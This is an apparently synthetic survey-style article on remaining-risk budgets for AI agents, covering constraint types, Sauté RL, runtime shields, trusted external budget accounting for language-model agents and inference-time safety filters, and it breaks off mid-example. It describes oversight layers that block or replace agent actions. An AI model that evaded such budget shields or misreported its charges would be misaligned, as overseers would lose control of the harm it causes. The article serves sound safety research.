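# Remaining-risk budgets carried by AI agents through an episode

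## What it means for an agent to carry a risk budget

A remaining-risk budget is a limit on how much harm or danger an AI agent may cause during one run of a task, along with a running count of how much of that limit is left. The idea has its fullest mathematical treatment in safe reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error while keeping some measure of damage within bounds. Planning research and investment management have their own versions. In 2026 several papers applied the idea to agents built on large language models, which can pay suppliers, delete data and sign contracts on someone's behalf.

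For example, a firm might ask an AI purchasing agent to restock its spare-parts warehouse in one working day. The agent compares suppliers, drafts orders, pays deposits and tidies the inventory database. The firm allows it to cause at most 10,000 dollars of unrecoverable loss over the day.

Many of an agent's actions can be undone, so "unrecoverable" needs a careful definition. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) counts only the loss that remains after compensation, recovery and revocation. By that measure, a cancelled draft, a completed order and a signed long-term contract count as very different losses, even if their face value is the same. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a shopping agent. The agent can easily remove an item from a cart, but it may need human approval before placing an order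 that would be expensive to return.

An episode is one run of the job from start to finish. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it knows. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a function from the current state to probabilities over actions, so the choice may be partly random. The reward is a number that scores progress on the task, such as getting parts in stock at a good price. The safety cost is a non-negative number that records the harm done at each step, measured here in dollars permanently lost. Designers keep reward and safety cost separate because, in a single combined score, a large enough saving on bearings could cancel out any loss.

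Write $c_t$ for the safety cost at step $t$ and $B$ for the limit. The remaining budget just before step $t$ is the limit minus everything charged so far:

$$b_t = B - \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} c_i$$

A charge is the amount that one action takes off this balance, and a single subtraction after each action keeps the figure current.

The remaining balance limits which actions the agent may take. Suppose that at ten in the morning the agent considers ordering a custom-made part that it cannot return, with a worst-case loss of 4,000 dollars. The full 10,000 dollars remains, so the order fits. By three in the afternoon, two suppliers have gone bankrupt holding deposits worth 7,000 dollars. Only 3,000 dollars remains, so the same order on the same terms no longer fits. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) defines the permitted actions at any moment as those whose own cost,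 added to the cost so far, stays within the limit with certainty.

A policy that ignores the balance therefore has to be too cautious or unsafe. Suppose an agent has two chances a day to buy, each with the same profit and an even chance of losing the whole 10,000 dollars. A policy that uses the balance buys the first time and buys again only if the first purchase didn't lose money, so it averages one and a half purchases. A policy that ignores the balance can buy only once, because buying both times would lose 20,000 dollars on one day in four. McMahan and Zhu proved that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large even with one state, two actions and two steps.

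*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to language-model agents. Before the agent acts, the system samples several possible outcomes of the proposed action, scores the danger of each, and takes an average weighted towards the worst ones. It compares this average with the remaining budget, so a risky early step restricts what the agent may do later.

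### Harm done, harm expected and the chance of failure

So far the budget has counted losses that occurred. Researchers also use "risk budget" for other quantities, and the difference is clearest when a gamble succeeds.

Suppose the purchasing agent deletes an old database table without checking the backup. There is a 1% chance that the backup is corrupt, in which case the firm loses records worth 50,000 dollars. The backup turns out to be fine. If the budget measures realised harm, the agent has used none of its 10,000 dollars. If it measures the probability of disaster, the agent has used one percentage point, and a firm that had allowed 5% for the day has 4% left. If it measures expected harm, the agent has used 500 dollars, which is 1% of 50,000.

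Papers differ in what the budget counts. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) counts harm that has actually occurred, so the remaining budget is the number of further units of damage the agent can sustain. In *ProSh* (2025), the budget is an approximate upper bound on expected future cost, and a filter falls back on the action it estimates to be safest when no other choice fits the budget. *RECREG* (2026) gives each step a share of the permitted probability of failure. It proves that the chance of ever failing stays within $\epsilon$ if the shares sum to no more than $\epsilon$ and a safe backup policy already meets the requirement from every starting state. For agents that run computer networks, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) also uses "risk" for a cap on the probability of a harmful change, and lists it beside caps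 on tool calls, tokens and time.

Some designs charge a cautious estimate of the loss in advance, which matches neither the average loss nor the actual one. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation of purchasing agents, an order permanently loses a quarter of its value on average, but the account is charged 52%, because the loss stays below that level in 95% of cases. A $10,000 order therefore has an expected loss of $2,500 and a charge of $5,200, while its actual loss is known only later. In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) also charges a reserve before the agent acts and gives no immediate refund if the act proves harmless. Under that rule, the lucky deletion would still use up some of the agent's budget, even though the account measures losses.

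### What the limit can require

We also need to specify how strictly a limit must hold. In the formulas below, $\pi$ is the policy, $T$ is the number of steps in the episode, and the probabilities and averages cover everything that could happen while the agent follows $\pi$.

An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost to stay within the limit with probability one, so in every episode that can occur:

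$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \le B\right] = 1$$

An expectation constraint requires only that the average total cost over possible episodes stay within the limit:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right] \le B$$

A chance constraint caps the probability, $\delta$, that a failure happens at any point in the episode:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[\text{failure at some step } t \le T\right] \le \delta$$

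Two policies for the warehouse show how much these constraints can differ. The first deletes the table every day without checking the backup and does no other harm. It loses 50,000 dollars on one day in a hundred, an average of 500 dollars a day, so it easily meets the expectation constraint but breaks the almost-sure one. It meets the chance constraint if the firm set the limit at 2%, but not if it chose 0.5%. The second policy checks every backup but loses exactly 9,000 dollars a day on deposits. It meets the almost-sure constraint, even though its average loss is eighteen times that of the first.

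*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an expectation constraint can imply a chance constraint if the cost is chosen suitably, though the two are not equivalent. An inequality in the survey by Wachi and colleagues shows why. If each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, the expected total cost is the expected number of unsafe steps, which is at least the probability of one or more such steps. Capping the expected number at $\delta$ therefore guarantees the chance constraint. The chance constraint does not guarantee the expectation constraint with the same cap, because an agent with a 1% chance of entering an unsafe state and then staying there for ten steps has a failure probability of 0.01 but an expected count of 0.1.

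### Can the agent see the balance?

The agent can observe the remaining budget, or an outside system can track it and use it to block actions without showing it to the agent.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) takes the first approach. Its simulated robots observe the remaining budget alongside their other readings, so the policy can learn to behave differently when little remains. To test how much this helps, Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget from the agent but kept the penalty for exceeding it. On a double-pendulum balancing task, performance dropped markedly and the agent left part of its budget unused, apparently as a precaution. Hiding the budget did little harm on a simpler pendulum task. Every test there began from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget changed in much the same way each time and observing it gave the agent little extra information.

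*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) takes the second approach. A shield sits between a learned driving policy and a simulated car. At each step, it sets a risk limit by dividing the remaining budget by the number of steps left, and lowers that limit in dense or fast-changing traffic. If the policy proposes an action that would exceed the limit, the shield substitutes a safer one. The policy needs no retraining and never observes the remaining budget. Across four driving environments, the average collision rate fell from 0.0822 without the shield to 0.0069 with it. Because the baseline had no shield at all, this comparison does not separate the benefit of tracking the remaining budget from the benefit of having any filter.

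Tomashevskiy describes the shield as more permissive early in an episode and stricter later, but the division rule alone does not produce that pattern. A limit of 10,000 over twenty steps allows 500 a step. After the car uses 500, the remaining 9,500 over nineteen steps allows 500 again. As long as each action stays within its share, later shares cannot shrink. The shield can become stricter only through the traffic adjustment, or after a step that exceeded its share because no available action stayed within it.

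Most designs for language-model agents keep track of the risk budget outside the model. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler put this accounting in a trusted layer of software beneath the agent. In Chen's design, the model holds no credentials and can only propose actions. A separate program calculates how much of the risk budget each action would use, then executes the action, replaces it with a safer default or passes it to a human.

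An outside system can also tell the agent how much of its budget remains. The experiments on this concern budgets of computing effort, measured in tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) or tool calls, rather than budgets of risk. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent the same enforced token cap under several conditions. The agent solved 53.5% of tasks with no mention of the cap, 57.9% with a sentence stating it, and 60.7% with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, so the gain from stating the cap is not evidence that knowing it helped. A countdown after every turn did no better than a neutral line in the same place. The tests used small open models on short repair tasks, which limits how far the result generalizes.

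Other work finds that budget awareness helps. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that a standard agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches whether its budget was 30 or 100, and that agents that tracked their budget performed better. The findings may disagree because an agent can count its searches exactly but, as Nabi and colleagues observe, estimates its token use poorly. General ability doesn't guarantee good estimates either. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to predict their remaining budget as they worked, and found a correlation of only about 0.35 between an agent's strength and its budget awareness. These experiments bear on whether a model takes in a stated balance, but they don't show how it would treat a balance of permitted damage.

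An agent can carry a remaining-risk budget under several kinds of limit. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, review methods that add a budget or a running cost to what the agent observes, and these methods are used for expectation, almost-sure and chance constraints. There are four competing views of what the limit should mean. One is that it must hold in every episode. Another is that it should hold on average, with a penalty on risk. A third treats the budget as a probability of failure to share out over the episode. The fourth, from investment management, sets a floor under losses, often in terms of drawdown (the fall in wealth from its highest value so far), and reduces risk as losses approach the floor. Proponents of these views disagree about whether a limit on every episode justifies its drawbacks compared with a limit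 on average, whether an agent takes risks because it has budget left, who should keep track of the budget, how the charges can become distorted, and when anyone should refill a spent budget.

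## The view that the limit must hold in every episode

Safe outcomes in some episodes do not always make up for harm in another. Sootla and colleagues give the example of a plane, where "landing with a probability of 0.99 may not be sufficient". Ninety-nine safe landings do not help the passengers if the hundredth flight crashes. McMahan and Zhu make the same argument about resources, writing that "a car cannot run on expected or future gas". A driver can still run out of gas on a route that uses less than a tankful on average.

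The view also has a practical argument in its favor. If the agent can see its remaining budget, the limit becomes part of its current situation, and ordinary reinforcement learning can handle it. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* that strict limits even help with learning, because an agent that has identified the unsafe actions has fewer policies left to search.

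Most of the theory comes from a few papers written between 2021 and 2023. The underlying technique is to treat the remaining risk budget as part of the state, which Sootla and colleagues trace to a 2005 control theory paper by Daryin and Kurzhanski.

### Turning a limit into part of the state

Sauté RL starts from a limit $d$ on total harm. Let $l_t$ be the safety cost at step $t$, counting from zero, and let harm at step $t$ count for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. The part of the limit still unspent before step $t$ is

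$$w = d - \sum_{m=0}^{t-1} \gamma^m l_m$$

Dividing $w$ by $\gamma^t$ expresses it in the units of the current step. Call the result $z_t$. It starts at $d$, and the update has the same form at every step, so the agent doesn't need a clock to interpret it:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the remaining budget is the limit minus the losses so far. With a smaller $\gamma$, the agent can lose more than the stated limit. Suppose the purchasing agent has a limit of 10,000 dollars, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and it loses 4,000 dollars at the first step. The remaining 6,000 dollars is divided by 0.9 and becomes 6,667 at the next step. If the agent loses that too, it has lost 10,667 dollars in total but still met the discounted limit. A firm that wants to cap total losses at 10,000 dollars needs $\gamma = 1$, which Sootla and colleagues used for Sauté RL in all their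 experiments.

The next step is to make overspending unattractive. The agent minimises a task cost $u$, which is the reward with its sign reversed. Sauté RL replaces this cost with a large constant $n$ whenever the balance is negative:

$$\tilde{u}_n(s,z,a) = \begin{cases} u(s,a) & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ n & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the state of the environment and $a$ is the action. The problem no longer has a separate constraint, and the Bellman equation holds on the pair of state and balance:

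$$V_n(s,z) = \min_a \Big( \tilde{u}_n(s,z,a) + \beta \, \mathbb{E}\big[V_n(s',z')\big] \Big)$$

The lowest cost achievable from here is the cost of the best action now plus the average lowest cost achievable from wherever that action leads, with $\beta$ discounting future task costs. Most reinforcement learning algorithms solve some version of this equation. The equation can fail when written in terms of $s$ alone, because what the agent can still achieve from a given state depends on how much of its risk budget it has already used. The proof requires fairly mild conditions, such as bounded costs and transitions that vary smoothly.

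Sauté RL is implemented as a wrapper around the environment. Sootla and colleagues applied it to five existing algorithms with almost no changes to them. Because the limit enters only as the starting value of $z$, one policy can work with several limits. They trained policies on limits drawn at random between 5 and 100 and ran them at 40 and 80. These policies kept to the new limits better than policies trained only at 60, which went over in some runs.

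### Why costs cannot be negative

The construction relies on harm only accumulating. If no safety cost is negative, an agent that is over the limit at any step is still over it at the end of the episode. Limiting the final total is then the same as limiting the running total at every step, so the penalty can apply as soon as $z$ falls below zero.

Refunds can cause Sauté RL to penalise an agent that finishes within its limit. Suppose the purchasing agent has a limit of 10,000 dollars, loses 12,000 by noon and recovers 3,000 by four o'clock. It finishes the day 9,000 down, but Sauté RL would have penalised it from noon until the refund arrived.

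McMahan and Zhu do allow negative costs, such as a car refuelling, so they have to choose which rule they mean. Their anytime constraint applies to the running total at each of the $H$ steps:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le B \ \text{ for every } k \le H\right] = 1$$

Under this rule, the loss at noon is a violation whatever happens later. The rule is right for fuel, because a car with an empty tank can't reach the next petrol station. Whether it is right for money depends on whether the firm can survive until four o'clock.

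### An infinite penalty and a large one

Sootla and colleagues proved that if $n$ is infinite and the best policy has a finite expected cost, then that policy stays within the limit with probability one. This follows because a policy with any chance of exceeding the limit would have an infinite expected cost.

Training requires a finite penalty $n$, though, which discourages overspending without ruling it out. In the double-pendulum task, $n$ was 200 and the ordinary task cost was between 0 and 1 per step. A 0.1% chance of overspending at the last step adds about 0.2 to the expected cost, so an agent should take that chance if it lowers the expected task cost by a larger amount. Overspending earlier adds more because the penalty repeats at every remaining step.

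Raising $n$ doesn't fully solve the problem. When Sootla and colleagues raised it from 0 to 100, fewer runs had unusually high safety costs. At 10,000 and 100,000, some runs had unusually high costs again, which the researchers attributed to numerical problems in training.

On the simple pendulum task, every test run of the Sauté policies stayed within the limit. On harder robot-navigation tasks with dozens of sensor readings, a few runs exceeded it. The evaluations used 100 runs, and a policy with a true violation rate of almost 3% could plausibly show no violations in that many. Testing on that scale can't establish that the limit holds with probability one, so that guarantee has to come from the theorem, which covers the idealised problem but not the trained network.

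### Why a policy that ignores the balance falls short

Castellano and colleagues give a small example in which an agent has two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and returns the agent to where it was. Going right ends the episode. The limit is $\Delta$ units of damage.

The best policy goes left $\Delta$ times and then right. A policy that looks only at the state, which never changes, can only go left with some fixed probability $q$. It goes left $\Delta + 1$ times in a row with probability $q^{\Delta+1}$, which is above zero unless $q$ is zero. With a limit of 5 and $q = 0.1$, the agent exceeds the limit in one episode in a million, which violates an almost-sure constraint. The only permitted policy without a remaining-risk budget goes right immediately and earns nothing.

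A clock would be enough for the agent here, since it could go left for exactly $\Delta$ steps. Castellano and colleagues also tested a variant in which going left does damage only 60% of the time. With a limit of 5, an agent with only a clock must stop after five moves in case all five do damage. An agent that can see its remaining budget can continue until the damage reaches five units, which takes more than eight moves on average.

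They also proved that the agent needs to remember only the balance in addition to the current state. Any policy that uses the full history and stays within the limit can be replaced by one that uses only the state and the balance, with the same expected reward and without breaking the limit. McMahan and Zhu proved a similar result for anytime constraints, and showed that the best policy never needs to be random.

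### The smallest balance that is safe

An agent also needs to know how much balance a given action requires. Castellano and colleagues define $k(s,a)$ as the smallest balance with which the agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and still be certain of finishing within the limit. Damage comes in single units, and $k$ satisfies

$$k(s,a) = \max_{s' \text{ possible}} \Big[ \mathbb{1}_{\text{damage}}(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k(s',a') \Big]$$

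The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{\text{damage}}$ is 1 if the move to $s'$ can do damage and 0 otherwise. The maximum is there because the limit must hold wherever the agent lands, and the minimum because the agent can then choose its next action.

For example, a warehouse robot might have three states: Start, Jammed and Goal. It needs no balance at Goal, and it has two actions in each of the other states.

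| State and action | What can happen | Average damage by the end | Smallest safe balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: ramp | Reaches Goal, with one unit of damage half the time | 0.5 | 1 |
| Start: aisle | 99%: reaches Goal unharmed. 1%: takes one unit of damage and jams | 0.02 | 2 |
| Jammed: pull free | Takes one unit of damage and reaches Goal | 1 | 1 |
| Jammed: push on | 50%: reaches Goal unharmed. 50%: takes one unit of damage and stays jammed | 1 | 2 |

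Setting every $k$ to zero and applying the equation repeatedly gives the last column. In the first round, all four values rise to 1, because each action can do one unit of damage. In the second round, the value for the aisle rises to 2, because there is one unit for the jam and at least one more for getting out of it. The value for pushing on rises to 2 for the same reason. The third round changes nothing, so these values are final. Starting from zero matters because adding the same constant to every entry gives another solution to the equation.

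On this view, a robot with a limit of 2 may take the aisle. If it jams, it has 1 left and must pull free, even though pushing on does no more damage on average. A robot with a limit of 1 must take the ramp, which does 25 times as much damage on average as the aisle. The probabilities play no part in the calculation, so a 1% chance of a jam counts as much as a 50% chance.

The example also shows why checking one step ahead isn't enough. With a balance of 1, entering the aisle seems safe, since it does at most one unit of damage. But if the robot then jams, it has no balance left and no action that stays within the budget. McMahan and Zhu's rule for permitted actions compares only the next charge with the balance, so it can lead into dead ends like this, which their planner has to find and avoid. The problem disappears if the agent always has an action that uses none of its balance. The stuck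 robot has no such action, but a purchasing agent usually does, because it can stop buying.

### How much the agent must know

To calculate $k$, the agent must know which outcomes are possible, though not how likely they are. Castellano and colleagues work out how many trials it takes to find out. Let $\mu$ be the smallest non-zero probability of any outcome. The chance of missing a given outcome in $N$ trials is at most $e^{-\mu N}$. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions there are at most $2|S|^2|A|$ outcomes to look for, since each move may or may not do damage. To keep the chance of missing any of them below $\delta$, it is enough to try each action in each state $N$ times, where

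$$N \ge \frac{1}{\mu} \log \frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta}$$

With 10 states, 2 actions and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is about 9. If the rarest outcome has a probability of 0.01, about 900 trials of each action in each state are enough, or 18,000 in all. If its probability is one in a million, about 9 million trials of each action in each state are enough, or 180 million in all.

Castellano and colleagues call this sample-efficient, and it is by the standards of the field, because the agent only has to see each outcome once. Learning a nearly optimal policy requires accurate estimates, and the number of trials needed grows quickly with the accuracy required and with how far ahead the agent must plan.

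But people who want an almost-sure limit are often worried about rare disasters, and the rarer the disaster, the more trials are needed, in proportion. The bound also assumes a simulator that can start from any state and try any action, including the dangerous ones. Someone also has to supply $\mu$, and if the rarest outcome is rarer than they assumed, the agent may never see it and can calculate a balance that is too low without any sign of error. If the warehouse robot tried the aisle 100 times, it would have a 37% chance of never jamming, in which case it would conclude that the aisle needs no balance.

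An almost-sure limit is guaranteed only within a model, which is a problem for agents that act in the open world, where almost any action has some tiny chance of serious harm. If the model includes all of those chances, there may be no policy that satisfies the limit, but if it leaves them out, the guarantee covers only the harms that somebody listed.

### The difficulty of finding the best policy

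Even with a complete model, finding the best policy can be slow. McMahan and Zhu show this with the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. One item comes up at each step, and the agent either takes it, which adds its value to the reward and its weight to the cost, or leaves it. Finding the best policy under an anytime constraint then means solving the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The result holds even with one state, two actions and no randomness.

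The problem is hard because there can be so many different balances. Fifteen yes-or-no choices can produce 32,768 different totals, and the exact method took about a minute on a problem of that length. With a single budget, however, the exact method is efficient if the costs have few enough digits. A budget of 10,000 dollars has about a million possible balances if the agent counts cents, but only 101 if every cost is a multiple of 100 dollars.

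With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that stays within all of them is NP-hard. Suppose each job must add wear to one of two machines, and each machine has its own wear limit. Assigning the jobs so that neither machine exceeds its limit is a packing problem. The difficulty doesn't arise if the agent can always do nothing without using any budget, since doing nothing stays within every limit.

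McMahan and Zhu also offer an approximation that rounds each charge down to a multiple of a fixed unit, so that many balances merge into one. Rounding omits less than one unit per step, so over $H$ steps the true total is less than $H$ units above the recorded one. For a purchasing agent with 20 steps and a limit of 10,000 dollars, a unit of 25 dollars keeps the overshoot below 500 dollars. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy that obeys the limit exactly, but it may lose up to 10,500 dollars.

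A firm that can't accept any overshoot of its 10,000-dollar limit can run the same method with the limit set at 9,500 dollars. The agent then never loses more than 10,000 dollars, but it may earn much less. For example, it can't place an order that puts 9,800 dollars at risk, even if that order is the only one with a large payoff. In tests on randomly generated problems, the two versions earned similar rewards even in the worst trial, and with a permitted overshoot of 10% the method handled 100 steps in about two seconds.

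### Violations during training

These guarantees apply only to the finished policy. An agent that learns by trial and error may cause harm while it discovers what is harmful, and Sauté RL does nothing to prevent that. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) introduces a follow-up method, Simmer, to reduce this harm. Simmer starts with a strict limit and relaxes it gradually, because stricter limits had led to smaller bursts of harm in training.

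One version uses a controller of the kind found in thermostats and factory equipment. It compares the harm observed so far with a schedule, and adjusts the limit based on the current gap and the accumulated past gaps. The other version learns when to move up or down a list of limits. It earns a reward for tightening the limit after too much harm and for loosening it when harm is well below the limit.

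On the pendulum task, both versions kept violations low after an initial burst. The controller did better, but it used a schedule that somebody had to plan. Sootla and colleagues regard the initial burst as unavoidable for an agent that starts without a model. Simmer has no provable guarantee, and it needs more training data because it learns a series of policies instead of one. McMahan and Zhu list learning without any violations as an open problem. Yu and colleagues, who study tasks that never end, count the violations that build up throughout learning.

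### Budget-conditioned reachability

An agent can avoid harmful experiments by learning from records of past behaviour. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) do this in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, using ship-tracking data from the Singapore Strait and other datasets. They estimate the lowest expected future harm for each state and action, and allow only actions whose estimate fits within the remaining budget. This estimate resembles the smallest safe balance, but it averages over possible outcomes instead of taking the worst one.

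That change affects what the limit means. Suppose the warehouse robot has a balance of 0.5. The aisle has an expected damage of 0.02, so it is allowed. But a robot that jams must then expect at least one more unit of damage, which its balance can't cover. Brahmanage and Kumar accept that exact tracking works only when nothing is random. For random environments they propose a "soft" update:

$$z' = V(s') + \frac{z - Q(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

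Here $Q(s,a)$ is the lowest expected harm from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s')$ is the lowest expected harm from the new state onwards. The agent's new balance is what it now needs, $V(s')$, plus the slack it had before. With $\gamma = 1$, the robot's slack is 0.48. Its balance is 0.48 if it gets through the aisle and 1.48 if it jams, so it is allowed to do more harm after it has just done damage.

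This makes sense for a limit on average harm, which Brahmanage and Kumar set out to satisfy and prove that their method does. The agent can still see its remaining budget, as in Sauté RL, but in a random environment the method does not guarantee that every episode stays within the limit. Across three families of benchmark tasks, 38 tasks in all, the average harm was 57%, 67% and 81% of the limit. On one robot task the average was 79% of the limit with a standard deviation of 210%, so some results must have been well over the limit.

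On the shipping task, the learned policy completed 88% of voyages and came too close to other ships at a rate of 0.26, compared with 0.30 for the recorded human navigators. Three other methods had lower rates, between 0.11 and 0.23, but completed fewer voyages, and the one with the lowest rate completed none.

### A balance for language models

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the Sauté balance to text generation. Its system, InferenceGuard, treats one response as an episode and each token as an action. A separate model scores the harm in the text. The balance starts at 10 and follows the same update as in Sauté RL.

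InferenceGuard samples several possible continuations, a few tokens at a time, and keeps the most promising ones, without changing the language model's weights. One version compares the continuations using a small network that takes the language model's internal state and the balance as input. It predicts whether any balance will remain at the end and how useful the finished response will be.

This ability to look ahead is essential. Ji and colleagues also added the balance to methods that choose one token at a time, and found that it didn't help, because the balance had no effect on the choice of token until it ran out, and by then the method couldn't recover. The warehouse robot that checks only its next step has the same problem.

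The almost-sure theorem also applies here, again provided that the best policy has a finite cost. In tests on a standard set of safety prompts, all responses stayed within the limit when the underlying model was Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. With Alpaca-7B, which had none, 91.04% did, so about one response in eleven broke a limit that is supposed to hold almost surely. The theorem describes the exact optimum, whereas the system searches a limited number of continuations using learned predictions. A response counted as safe if the scoring model's total was 10 or less, so any harm the scorer missed was not counted. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat safeguards) to future work.

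Two methods from 2026 do not keep a running balance. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) judge each response as safe or unsafe only once it is complete, so there is no running total. At each token, they estimate the probability that the response will end up safe and block any token that would lower that probability below a threshold $c$. If the estimates are exact, every response has at least a probability $c$ of being safe.

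They also bound the share of safe responses that the filter changes needlessly. If the unfiltered model is safe 90% of the time on every prompt, the bound is 11% for a threshold of 0.5 and 44% for a threshold of 0.8. A threshold of 1 would restore the every-episode guarantee, but as the threshold approaches 1, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits needless changes.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead applies a single penalty weight to harm, estimated from a small calibration set. It combines helpfulness and weighted harm into one score and uses it to choose among responses. When it chooses token by token, the weight is only a heuristic and does not guarantee that the limit holds.

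## The view that the limit should hold on average and risk should have a price

A strict limit forces the warehouse robot onto the ramp, where it does about 500 units of damage over a thousand trips, compared with 20 in the aisle. An owner who pays for a whole fleet's repairs out of one account cares about the total and would choose the aisle.

The standard model for such an owner is the constrained Markov decision process. The agent moves from state to state, earning a reward $r_t$ at each step, and seeks the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that meet the expectation constraint.

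### One price for every unit of harm

Suppose the purchasing agent may lose at most 300 dollars a day on average, and can place any of three orders.

| Order | Profit before losses | Expected loss | Profit per dollar of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings | 900 | 100 | 9 |
| Motors | 1,200 | 400 | 3 |
| Sensors | 500 | 500 | 1 |

Bearings earn the most profit per dollar of expected loss, so the agent orders them every day. That leaves 200 dollars of the limit, which is half the expected loss of a motor order, so the agent orders motors on half of the days. On average, it earns 1,500 dollars a day and uses exactly the full limit. Raising the limit by one dollar would let it order motors slightly more often and earn 3 dollars more. The shadow price is therefore 3, and the agent can judge each order separately by checking whether its profit exceeds three times its expected loss.

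The general method is to subtract a price $\lambda \ge 0$ for every unit by which the policy exceeds the limit. The result is called the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r_t\right] - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t c_t\right] - B\right) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t (r_t - \lambda c_t)\right] + \lambda B$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so once somebody fixes the price, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$ and no constraint.

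If a policy stays within the limit, the bracket after the first $\lambda$ is zero or negative, so $L$ is at least as large as the policy's reward. At any given price, the highest value of $L$ is therefore a ceiling on what a permitted policy can earn. At a price of 3, the bearings contribute 600 dollars, the motors nothing, and $\lambda B$ another 900, so the ceiling is 1,500 dollars. The agent already earns that much, so no permitted policy can do better. At a price of 2 or 4, the ceiling is 1,700 dollars, which is correct but less useful. Altman showed in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that, under appropriate conditions, the lowest ceiling equals the best achievable reward, as it does here.

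Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, give matching conditions for tasks that the agent repeats forever. A policy is optimal if it stays within the limit, if the price is zero whenever some of the limit goes unused, and if every action maximises reward minus the price of harm. They also prove that the same price applies in every state the agent can reach. This is the strongest argument for the view, because the agent can use a single number to weigh harm against reward everywhere, and so accept harm where it brings the most reward.

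### Why the best policy may need a coin toss

A price alone can't make the purchasing agent use the full limit without exceeding it. At 2.99, the agent would order motors every day and lose 500 dollars on average, which breaks the limit. At 3.01, it would never order them and would leave 200 dollars of the limit unused. At exactly 3, it is indifferent between ordering motors and not, so it needs a coin toss to meet the limit exactly. Without the coin toss, the best permitted policy is to order only bearings, which yields 900 dollars a day instead of 1,500.

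*ProSh* gives an even smaller example, in which the limit is 0.5 and the best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. Its expected reward and expected cost are both 0.5. An almost-sure constraint would rule this policy out, because some episodes have a cost above 0.5.

The agent needs little randomising, though. Ross proved in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* that an agent with $K$ limits on long-run average costs never needs to randomise in more than $K$ states, provided that every fixed policy leads to a single recurring set of states. With one limit, it needs to randomise in at most one state, but it might toss a coin every time it visits that state. For discounted costs, Feinberg and Shwartz described optimal policies in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) in which the number of limits also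 restricts how much the agent randomises along any one path.

### Dividing the balance among possible futures

An agent with an expectation constraint can also carry a remaining budget, but it can't update the balance just by subtracting each loss. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, have the planner choose a balance for every state that might come next. If the current balance is $b$ and the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the new balances $b'(s')$ must satisfy

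$$c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b'(s') \le b$$

The current cost plus the probability-weighted average of the later balances must not exceed the current balance. Each later balance must also cover the lowest expected cost the agent can achieve from the corresponding state. Within those rules, the planner can give some branches more than others, and it picks the division with the highest expected reward.

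The warehouse robot shows how uneven the division can be. Its limit is 0.02, the average damage in the aisle. Entering the aisle does 0.01 units of damage on average. The robot gets through 99% of the time, and its balance can then be 0. If it jams, the expected further damage is one unit, so its balance has to be 1. The total is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.02, which meets the limit. The jammed robot's allowance is now fifty times the original limit, even though it has already done one unit of damage.

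A balance of this kind describes planned future harm. It does not record past harm, so it would be a mistake to read it as the amount left after past harm has been subtracted.

### Haviv's objection

Haviv argued in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that limits on averages can lead to strange decisions. In the example, the agent ends up in one of three loops and stays there forever. Some states are "bad", and the agent's expected rate of visits to them must not exceed 0.125. Half of the time, chance sends the agent into the first loop, where it earns nothing and visits bad states at a rate of 0.2. Otherwise it chooses between the second loop, which pays 10 dollars a step, and the third, which pays 20 dollars a step and has a bad-state rate of 0.1.

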